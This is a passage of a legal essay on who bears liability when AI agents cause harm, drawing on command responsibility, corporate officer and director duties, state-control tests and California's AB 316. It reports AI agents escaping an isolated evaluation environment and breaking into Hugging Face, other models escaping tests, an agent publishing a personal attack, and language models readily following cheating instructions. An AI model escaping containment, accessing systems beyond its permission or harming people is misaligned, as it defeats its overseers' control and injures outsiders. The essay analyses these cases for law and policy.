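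Later tribunals were more precise about how much control and knowledge a commander must have had. *Čelebići* (1998) concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped detainees. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out three elements:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish it.
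2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crime or had already done so.
3. The superior did not do what was necessary and reasonable to stop the crime or, afterwards, to see the culprits punished.

The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice, whatever his formal position. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated military supplies in the area and later held a regional command, because he had no authority over the guards. The appeals judges agreed in 2001 that even substantial influence is not effective control. They also held that a superior has "reason to know" only if available information would have alerted them to the crimes, and that failing to look for such information is not enough.

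The third element was decisive in *Bemba*. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, sent about 1,500 soldiers to the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president put down a rebellion. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016 of murders, rapes and looting by those soldiers, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found that part of the conviction went beyond the charges and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes from another country. Bemba had warned his troops, set up inquiries and put several soldiers on trial for looting. These measures had achieved little, but the majority said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and that judges should not rely on hindsight.

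None of these cases depended on who had specified the crimes. At Čelebići, the guards decided how to treat the prisoners and knew what they were doing, so Mucić was not using them as innocent agents. He was liable for an omission, because his authority over the armed guards gave him a duty to keep them within the law. A commander who says only "take the village" has the same duty as one who plans every step.

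### Soldiers and civilians

Article 28 of the Rome Statute has separate rules for military commanders and other superiors. The rules differ mainly in the knowledge they require for liability, as Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

| Rule | Who it covers | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | All superiors | Knew, or had reason to know |
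| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders and people acting as commanders | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

The military standard is the strictest. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that it amounts to negligence, because commanders have to find out what their forces are doing even if nothing has alerted them. Civilian liability is also narrower in scope. It covers only crimes connected with activities under the superior's effective responsibility and control, because a manager does not have a commander's power over subordinates outside work.

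Suppose the head of research at an AI company receives a daily log but never opens it, and one entry shows that an agent has left its test environment. Under a military standard, a court would probably find that the head of research should have known. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia might have reached the same result, since the information was available. The civilian standard requires conscious disregard of a warning, so an unread log would not be enough. It would take more, perhaps evidence that the head of research had stopped reading the logs to avoid bad news. If a legislature copied Article 28, the civilian standard would apply to most people who run AI agents, because most of them are civilians.

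### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias would apply the doctrine directly to autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that select and attack targets in enemy networks. A commander who releases one into a complicated network may not intend or know that it will attack civilians, and so may not be guilty as a perpetrator. But they argue that the commander's relationship with the weapon is like the relationship with a soldier. The soldier and the weapon both make their own decisions within limits the commander sets, and the commander can give them orders, monitor them and withdraw them. The commander controls the weapon through technical means instead of the training and discipline used for soldiers.

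Spadaro replies that a weapon is an object and cannot be anyone's subordinate. The trial judges in *Bemba* listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to promote and discipline soldiers and to represent them in negotiations. In Spadaro's view, several of these make sense only for human beings. The power to withdraw a weapon or restrict where it operates applies to autonomous weapons, but equally to every other weapon in an arsenal. Coco agrees that controlling a weapon differs in kind from controlling people.

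The second objection is that a superior's liability derives from a subordinate's crime, and software cannot form the mens rea for a crime. This resembles the problem of the missing wrongdoer in vicarious liability. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers. The first is that a weapon could have the necessary mental state, because the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness of a circumstance or a consequence, and a weapon can detect circumstances and predict consequences. They prefer the second, that "crime" here means only the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians. If a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians, the soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing is still liable.

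Spadaro answers that an excuse is exceptional for a human being, whereas a machine always lacks a guilty mind. That is true, but if the commander of the impaired soldier is liable because civilians need protection from anyone the commander sends into battle, it is hard to see why rarity should matter. A better answer, which Spadaro gives elsewhere in the article, may be that the law of war forbids the soldier to kill civilians, even if it excuses him afterwards, but imposes no duties on weapons. This probably settles the matter under present law.

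The requirement of a crime also protects commanders whose subordinates operate autonomous weapons. If an operator had no reason to expect that a weapon would attack a school, the operator may have committed no crime, and then the commander is not liable either. Spadaro accepts this result for a first malfunction. After that, both are on notice that the weapon can malfunction, and a commander who lets the operator use it again without repairs may be liable for the harm it then causes.

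### A separate offence of neglected duty

Command responsibility can be understood either as a share of responsibility for the subordinates' murders or as a separate offence of neglecting a duty. In *Halilović* (2005), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the second view and held that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself". The punishment depends on the commander's own failure, in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes.

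Buchan and Tsagourias favour this reading because it blames commanders only for what they did or failed to do. They also think it makes the weapon's lack of mens rea less important. Coco suggests that it could develop into a broad duty to take feasible precautions, including against harm by AI systems, but warns that the law would have to change considerably first. Most scholars and judges still hold that the commander is responsible for the crimes themselves, according to a commentary that Spadaro cites.

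The separate-offence reading only partly avoids the objection. Even under *Halilović*, a commander is liable because subordinates have committed crimes. Canada has made a commander's breach of responsibility a separate offence, but its statute still requires another person to have committed an international crime. To cover software, a legislature would have to define the offence by the harm, for example as failing to take reasonable measures to stop a weapon from attacking civilians.

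Spadaro opposes extending the doctrine because it would punish people for events they could neither predict nor control. This objection is strong against convicting a careless commander of murder, but weaker against a lesser offence with a lesser penalty, especially if the prosecution has to prove that the commander could have done something useful and did not.

### Punishing software

The Rome Statute requires commanders to "prevent or repress" crimes, and the trial judges in *Bemba* defined repressing as subduing, restraining or holding back. Although a commander cannot court-martial a program, Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a commander can repress a weapon's misconduct by correcting the defect, sending the weapon back to its programmers or taking it out of service.

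Spadaro does not regard reprogramming a weapon as punishment, because it achieves neither retribution nor deterrence, and the example does not change how other weapons behave. Effective control means the ability to prevent or punish, so Spadaro argues that a superior who can never punish a weapon does not have effective control over it. This seems too strict, because *Čelebići* describes the two abilities as alternatives. Deactivation also achieves one traditional aim of punishment, stopping an offender from reoffending, more reliably than a prison sentence does. Reprogramming can also correct every copy of a program at once.

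The duty to punish also helps establish what happened and who was responsible. Someone who quietly deletes a faulty agent and its logs stops it from causing further harm but makes it harder to find out who could have prevented the first incident. For software, a duty to report incidents and preserve evidence would have to replace the court martial.

Software can also stay in use after the commander who deployed it leaves. International courts have generally refused to hold new commanders liable for failing to punish crimes that their troops committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, arguing that a commander who learns that an inherited weapon has attacked civilians should have it reprogrammed or withdrawn, and should try to disarm a weapon planted by a predecessor if it has not yet gone off. A manager who inherits an AI agent from a departing colleague may be in a similar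 position, because the manager did not set it up but now has better access to it than anyone else.

### Control before deployment

A superior cannot prevent an attack that ends before anyone learns of it. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a weapon may choose and attack a target within nanoseconds, or send back so much data that no one can follow it. They also discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The facility had no connection to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside.

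In such cases, commanders have most of their control before releasing the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias expect a commander to test the weapon, limit where and for how long it can operate, give it a list of protected targets and understand it well enough to intervene. The commander need not check every line of code, but a reasonable commander would not release a weapon into an environment where its behaviour is untested or unpredictable.

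These precautions count as measures to prevent a crime, but the ability to take them may not amount to effective control, because courts require a commander to have had control when the crimes took place or were about to take place. A court could treat the launch as that moment if the attack followed immediately, but the argument would be strained if the weapon ran for weeks before any crime occurred. Buchan and Tsagourias say that the duty to control a weapon continues after its release. They also concede that a rogue weapon, which pursues a goal outside the commander's instructions, is beyond effective control, so their version of the doctrine would not cover the case that people worry about most.

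The law of war separately requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Spadaro points out that a breach of this duty can make a state responsible but is not in itself an international crime. Choices made before an attack can therefore create some kinds of responsibility even if they are not enough to convict a commander.

### Company officers and directors

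American law has a criminal rule for company executives that does not depend on a subordinate's guilt. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who managed a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. The Court held that the federal food and drug statute covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.

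*United States v. Park* (1975) explained what this meant in a large organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, and a later inspection found that the problem remained. Park said he had delegated sanitation to reliable people. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had not done so. An officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak.

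*Park* resembles command responsibility without a requirement of knowledge. It also avoids the objection about machines, since the statute prohibits holding food for sale in filthy conditions, whoever or whatever caused them. Rats caused the filth in *Park*, and the conviction did not require a guilty mind. But the doctrine depends on a statute of that kind, and courts have mostly confined it to minor offences that protect public health and safety. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, so an executive's authority over an AI agent would not be enough for a conviction.

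Directors also have a civil duty of oversight, from a Delaware case, *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors, and its shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse it. The court said that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court later added that directors who have a system must not consciously ignore its reports. For either failure, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

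Few claims succeed under this test. One that got past the first stage, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned an ice cream company whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Food safety was essential to the company's only business, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring it. In 2023, a Delaware judge held that senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. Directors and officers owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages go to the company. If an AI agent broke into an outsider's computers, the outsider could not sue on this basis.

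### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI almost certainly had the power to prevent its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. The harder questions are what people at OpenAI knew and whether they did enough.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do. The company calls the agents' actions unintended and attributes them to the models' attempts to solve the evaluations. It also describes unexpected activity by agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the intrusion among themselves over several days.

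California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and withheld information from investigators, and it says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

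OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said the company takes the problem seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and breached other organisations. This may help OpenAI argue that containment is difficult, but knowing about the difficulty is also a reason to take more precautions.

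The doctrine of command responsibility does not apply here, but its three elements help sort these claims. The agents' speed is a weak argument that no one could control them. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, which was long enough for a person to intervene if someone was watching and had a way to stop the agents.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Article 28 sets different standards of knowledge for civilian superiors and military commanders. Roughly, a civilian superior could be liable for ignoring clear signs but not for missing them, while a military commander might be liable for either. According to OpenAI's report, the company detected the unexpected behaviour, but California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had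 lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed odd behaviour but did not understand how far it had gone.

The third element may be the most difficult for OpenAI. The company reported that the safeguards it uses for public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. That suggests a precaution was available, although some safeguards could have interfered with the purpose of the test. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it could show that such monitoring was impractical during the evaluations, or that it had reasonably relied on the test environment's isolation.

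Although California calls the incident "OpenAI's attack", its claims, for unfair business practices and public nuisance, concern the company's own decisions and statements. The state does not have to prove a crime or decide whose act the intrusion was. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a clean river or, on California's theory, the safety of computer networks. California courts have held that a company can be liable for helping to create a nuisance even if it no longer controls the source. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it rejected a claim against an opioid manufacturer partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. OpenAI was still running its agents, so it could be liable under either view if the other requirements are met.

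The lawsuit names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no executive. By contrast, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. A prosecutor could not use *Park* to pursue an individual over Hugging Face without a suitable statute. A shareholder relying on *Caremark* would need evidence about the board, such as minutes showing that directors heard about the earlier incidents and chose to do nothing. Safety policies would make it difficult to allege a complete absence of oversight, even if employees had not followed them.

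### States and armed groups

International courts have also decided when a state is responsible for an armed group it supports but does not command in detail. In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this support was not enough to make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. The United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. It was still responsible for its own conduct, including supporting the contras and giving them a manual that encouraged unlawful violence.

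Buchan and Tsagourias explain that "effective control" here means control over a wrongful act, whereas in command responsibility it means control over subordinates. A commander who could discipline a unit may have effective control over it without directing any of its operations.

In *Tadić* (1999), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the *Nicaragua* test for organised groups. It had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the war in Bosnia an international conflict. It held that overall control of the group was enough. A state has overall control if it equips or finances the group and helps coordinate or plan its military activity in general, even if it gives no instructions about particular attacks. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later approval. It reasoned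 that members of an organised group follow the group's rules and leaders, so a state that controls the group does not have to instruct each member.

MJ Rathbun's operator said they had supplied the tools and standing orders but had not directed the attack on Shambaugh. If the two tests applied to AI agents, that would fall short of effective control of the operation, but it might amount to overall control. The same is true of OpenAI and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI's position may be closer to that of a government whose own soldiers have exceeded their orders. International law attributes those soldiers' official acts to the state regardless of how closely it controlled the operation.

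The International Court of Justice returned to the disagreement in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It kept the *Nicaragua* test, saying that overall control stretched the link between a state and an act too far, though it might still be suitable for classifying a conflict. The court therefore did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serbs, knew of the serious risk and did nothing. But it awarded Bosnia no money, since Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

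## How control tests can reward loose instructions

A principal usually decides how closely to control an agent, so if liability depends on the control actually exercised, the principal can avoid liability by exercising less. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that developers and operators may point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability, and that a naive use of agency law could make this easier. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who wrote in 2021 that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control" their AI programs.

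American courts once created a similar incentive for online services. In 1991, a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because the company had no chance to review the contents. Four years later, a state court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, largely because Prodigy screened posts for offensive content. A service could therefore protect itself by not screening posts. Congress removed the incentive in 1996 by protecting services whether or not they screen, which usually leaves the victim with no claim against the service.

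Gervais and Nay deny that agency law rewards neglect. In their account, a principal who gives an agent discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so a broad instruction increases the principal's exposure. But they assume that a court has already accepted the principal as something like an employer. Oliver is worried about the earlier step, when the court decides whether the principal had enough control to count as one. A loose instruction does not reduce the right to control, so principals have little reason to be vague unless the court looks for day-to-day direction instead.

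### The price of neglect

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to deal with its suppliers. Without supervision, the agent has a 10% chance of causing an outsider a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is $10,000. Supervision costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 3%, which reduces the expected loss to $3,000. Supervision is worth having because its cost plus the remaining expected loss is $5,000, compared with $10,000 without it.

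If only supervisors are liable, however, a company that supervises the agent pays the whole $5,000, while one that ignores it pays nothing and leaves the outsider to bear the expected loss of $10,000. The figures are the same if the company spends the $2,000 on writing careful instructions instead of watching the agent.

The table compares this rule with three others. The last column shows the position of a company that could not supervise the agent.

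| Who is liable | Expected cost of supervising | Expected cost of neglect | Expected cost if supervision is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies that supervised | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Any company with the power to supervise | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Only companies that carelessly failed to use that power | $2,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Any company that used the agent (strict liability) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

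All three alternatives make supervision the cheaper choice. They differ in who bears the $3,000 of expected loss that remains when the company has been careful. The outsider bears it if liability depends on carelessness, and the company bears it under the other two rules.

A rule based on the power to supervise also has a weakness, because companies can give up that power. A company could choose an agent that nobody can monitor or stop, and then truthfully say that it could not supervise the agent. Its expected cost would again fall to zero. To prevent this, a court would have to treat the decision to run such an agent as something the company controlled.

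Loose instructions can be the better choice. If supervision cost $8,000 and prevented only $7,000 of expected loss, the company would do better to leave the agent unsupervised. Under strict liability, the company would do so and pay for any harm. Under a negligence rule, the outsider would bear the loss, because it is not negligent to skip a precaution that costs more than it saves.

### Principals who are powerless or poor

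Strict liability cannot make a company more careful if the company could have done nothing to prevent the harm, but it can affect whether the company uses the agent at all. An agent that earns its user $6,000 and causes an expected loss of $10,000 to outsiders does more harm than good, and a user who has to pay for the harm will probably give it up. Liability only discourages use this way if the user knows about the risk. If someone bought an ordinary-looking subscription and had no idea the agent was dangerous, strict liability only compensates the victim, and it may be fairer to charge someone else.

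Principals who cannot pay damages are a problem under every rule. A company with only $15,000 can't lose more than that, however much damage its agent does. Neglect costs it 10% of $15,000, or $1,500. Supervision costs $2,000 plus 3% of $15,000, or $2,450, so the company neglects the agent even under strict liability. With these figures, strict liability encourages supervision only if the company has more than about $28,600 to lose. A rule based on carelessness lowers that threshold to $20,000, because a careful company owes no damages.

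Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer can check whether anyone is supervising the agent. Before adding its own costs, the insurer could charge $3,000 for a supervised agent and $10,000 for an unsupervised one. The insurance would have to be compulsory because a company with little to lose has little reason to buy it.

### Cheating by setting a goal

These calculations assume that principals care only about money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether people also feel less guilty when they can leave the dishonest details to a machine.

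In the first experiment, 597 people privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a program report for them. Some of these participants had to write an explicit rule for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of examples to train the program, one honest and two showing different amounts of cheating. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

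About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training examples and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people had the same options, but those in the three delegation groups could also report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

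The figure for the dial is a poor guide to how people use AI agents, which usually take instructions in ordinary language. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote such instructions for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules. They did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more than the human. A similar experiment about declaring income for tax found only a small difference, with participants wanting human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines 82.9%.

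People using the dial could also see that they were trading accuracy for profit. Someone who tells an agent to fix software bugs, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, may not be thinking about honesty at all. The experiments are therefore better evidence about principals who suspect their goal will require something improper and would rather not spell it out.

The difference in how the agents responded was larger. Across the die and tax experiments, people complied with about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 60% to 95%. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different. Still, an employer who hints at something dishonest normally risks a refusal, and replacing the employee with an obedient agent removes that check. The most effective remedy tested was adding an explicit ban on the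 particular form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less effective.

The experiments suggest that many people take advantage of deniability even when they can gain at most a few cents per roll. No participant risked a fine or a lawsuit, so the experiments do not measure how liability would change behaviour. But a legal rule that excused principals for leaving the means open would add a financial reward to the moral deniability they already gain.

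### How observers divide the blame

Principals might also gain from loose instructions because other people blame them less. The five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* used variations of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after a user interacts with it. Participants from Britain and the United States rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

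In the first experiment, the user had only asked the system to make money. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causality and the user 42. The second experiment divided about 160 people into three groups and varied what the user had decided:

| What the user decided | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
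| Only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means, and barely changed further when the AI chose the goal as well. The first drop may reflect the user's innocence rather than the looser instruction, because the user who chose the means had asked for a crime, while the user who set only the goal had asked for something lawful. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a story about a user who says "make money" while expecting the system to steal it.

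A third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the human above 90 for causality and the AI below 30. They therefore judged a human who chose criminal means more harshly than an AI that did the same.

The fourth experiment, also with about 160 people, added a developer to the story. In one version, the user set only the goal and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause as the AI, and the user significantly less of a cause than when the story had no developer. So when an AI chooses its own means and people look for a responsible human, they may focus on the developer and pay less attention to the user who left the system unsupervised.

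The fifth result is the most awkward for courts. The researchers told another 160 people the same story but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. For users who had set only the goal, the average causality rating fell from 51 to 25 and the blame rating from 50 to 28, even though the users had done exactly the same thing in both versions. The comparison is a little less secure because the groups were recruited for separate experiments, but the drop is large.

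Jurors often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so these results may help predict how they would react to a defendant who describes an agent's architecture in detail. The results cannot show that the defendant deserves less blame. If changing the description halves a rating, judges have a reason to tell jurors which kind of control matters. Popular opinion also has little bearing on whether a rule encourages precautions or compensates victims, and a survey about a fictional bank hack cannot measure either effect.

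### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

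One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. The automatic safety systems responded, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and had decided not to shut down the reactor.

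Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety practices, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that drove itself.

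A court that considers only the control someone exercised can blame a person who had little chance to prevent the harm and excuse the people who had more. Suppose a company gives one employee the job of approving 2,000 agent actions in an eight-hour day, about 14 seconds for each, and the employee approves a harmful payment. The employee made the last human decision, while the managers who designed the process never saw the payment. If the court instead asks who could have prevented the harm, it will consider how little the employee could do in 14 seconds and that the managers could have hired more reviewers or given the agent fewer powers.

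The same risk applies to the supervision in the numerical example. A company could spend its $2,000 on a reviewer who has no real chance of catching anything. It would then have someone to blame, but the chance of harm would stay at 10%.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

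The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), still allows defendants to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. A developer can therefore blame a user for misusing the system, and a user can blame the developer for a defect.

Supporters said the law would encourage companies to check AI products carefully before using them. The trade group TechNet objected that it would create something close to strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, rejected this objection because the bill did not change the grounds on which a defendant could be liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) likewise said that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The committee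 knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument that the bill bans, and the only attempt it cited was the Air Canada case.

The committees' replies answer the industry's objection, but they also show that the statute removes an excuse without creating any liability. If a court held only supervisors liable, the neglectful company in the example would not need an excuse, because the outsider would have no claim against it.

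AB 316 is more useful in disputes about causation. An independent event can sometimes break the legal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and according to an analysis by the California Legislature, defendants might describe an AI system's decision as such an event. The statute should prevent this. The Assembly committee also expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text appears to allow that argument. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on September 2 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the earlier version might exclude evidence about foreseeability.

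Courts now have to separate the argument that an agent acted by itself from the argument that nobody could have foreseen what it did, though both may rest on the same facts. If California law applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could not make the first argument, but could still say that nobody would have expected an agent that fixes software to write a personal attack. Shambaugh might answer that the operator had told the agent to blog and respond without asking, which made some kind of public quarrel foreseeable.

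### Objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) considers a different way to escape liability. If a rule depends on intent, a person might avoid it by using a program instead of a human. Ayres and Balkin think that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

They propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If the law already demands more than ordinary care, as it does from a financial adviser who owes clients duties of loyalty, the same standard would apply when the adviser uses AI.

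Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about freedom. American politicians need extra proof of fault to win a defamation case, because an easier test might frighten people out of legitimate criticism. A program cannot be frightened, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. They would compare a language model that invents crimes to a defective product and expect its designers to test it, filter its output and correct problems as they appear. A person who asks a model for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, and publishes them would count as having acted with the necessary guilty knowledge.

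This approach gives the right incentive in the numerical example. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Supervision costs $2,000 and prevents $7,000 of expected harm, so a company that skips it is careless, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Such figures are seldom available in real cases. Nobody could have told MJ Rathbun's operator how much less likely a defamatory post would be if the operator read each one.

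Gervais and Nay think courts can find intent without a mind, and they criticise Ayres and Balkin's starting point. The disagreement is fairly small in practice, since Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs.

A stronger objection is that the threat of liability can frighten the people behind the programs into silence. Someone who runs an agent that comments on politics may shut it down if a careless error is enough to make them liable. Ayres and Balkin reply to a related point about the public's interest in hearing what AI systems produce, but not to this one. Their approach could also lead to an odd distinction. An operator who reads a post about a politician and publishes it personally would keep most of the protection that human speakers have, while one whose agent publishes the same post unread might be liable for carelessness. This distinction may be an advantage,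 because it gives operators a reason to read the posts.

Reasonable care is also a doubtful substitute for intent in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as an area where intent matters, but their two worked examples are defamation and copyright. Convicting a careless user of fraud because an agent lied would be a much bigger step than making the user pay for the victim's losses.

Finally, a duty of care may not fully satisfy Ayres and Balkin's own principle, because vicarious liability applies even to careful employers. If the owner of an AI agent only has to be careful, replacing the employee with the agent still saves the owner money, because outsiders bear the $3,000 of expected loss that supervision does not prevent. They endorse the general idea that principals answer for their agents, and they accept strict liability where the law already imposes it on humans. A court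 that followed the principle consistently would have to hold some careful owners liable.

### Who can prevent or repair the harm

Kolt suggests basing the division of liability among the people who design, operate and use an agent on how well each could have prevented the harm and whether they have the resources to repair it, rather than mainly on blame. Relevant evidence would include each party's access to safety test results, ability to change how the agent works, and technical and financial resources.

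Kolt would also borrow from the rules on negligent selection and supervision. Those rules cover only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A principal could avoid liability because the agent was unpredictable, even though its unpredictability made it dangerous. Without any limit, though, the rule would come close to strict liability.

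The two halves of Kolt's test, ability to prevent harm and ability to pay for it, may identify different parties. MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the attack by reading the post, but may have had little money. The companies that supplied the models probably had plenty of money, but each saw only part of what the agent was doing. Kolt does not say how to weigh the two abilities against each other. If ability to pay counts for too much, a rich company could be liable mainly because it is rich, and the person best placed to prevent the harm would have less reason to try.

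Making liability depend on access to information could also penalize safety testing. A company that tests its agents learns about dangers and becomes better able to prevent them, which could make it liable where an ignorant competitor would not be. Courts could avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a company could have found out at a reasonable cost. Gervais and Nay argue similarly that in criminal cases, a court may infer that a company knew of the danger if it deployed an agent in a high-risk setting and deliberately avoided testing it when practical tests existed.

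Kolt identifies another bad incentive that the standard of care could create. Agency law expects more from an agent with special skills, so an AI agent built for medicine or law might have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe.

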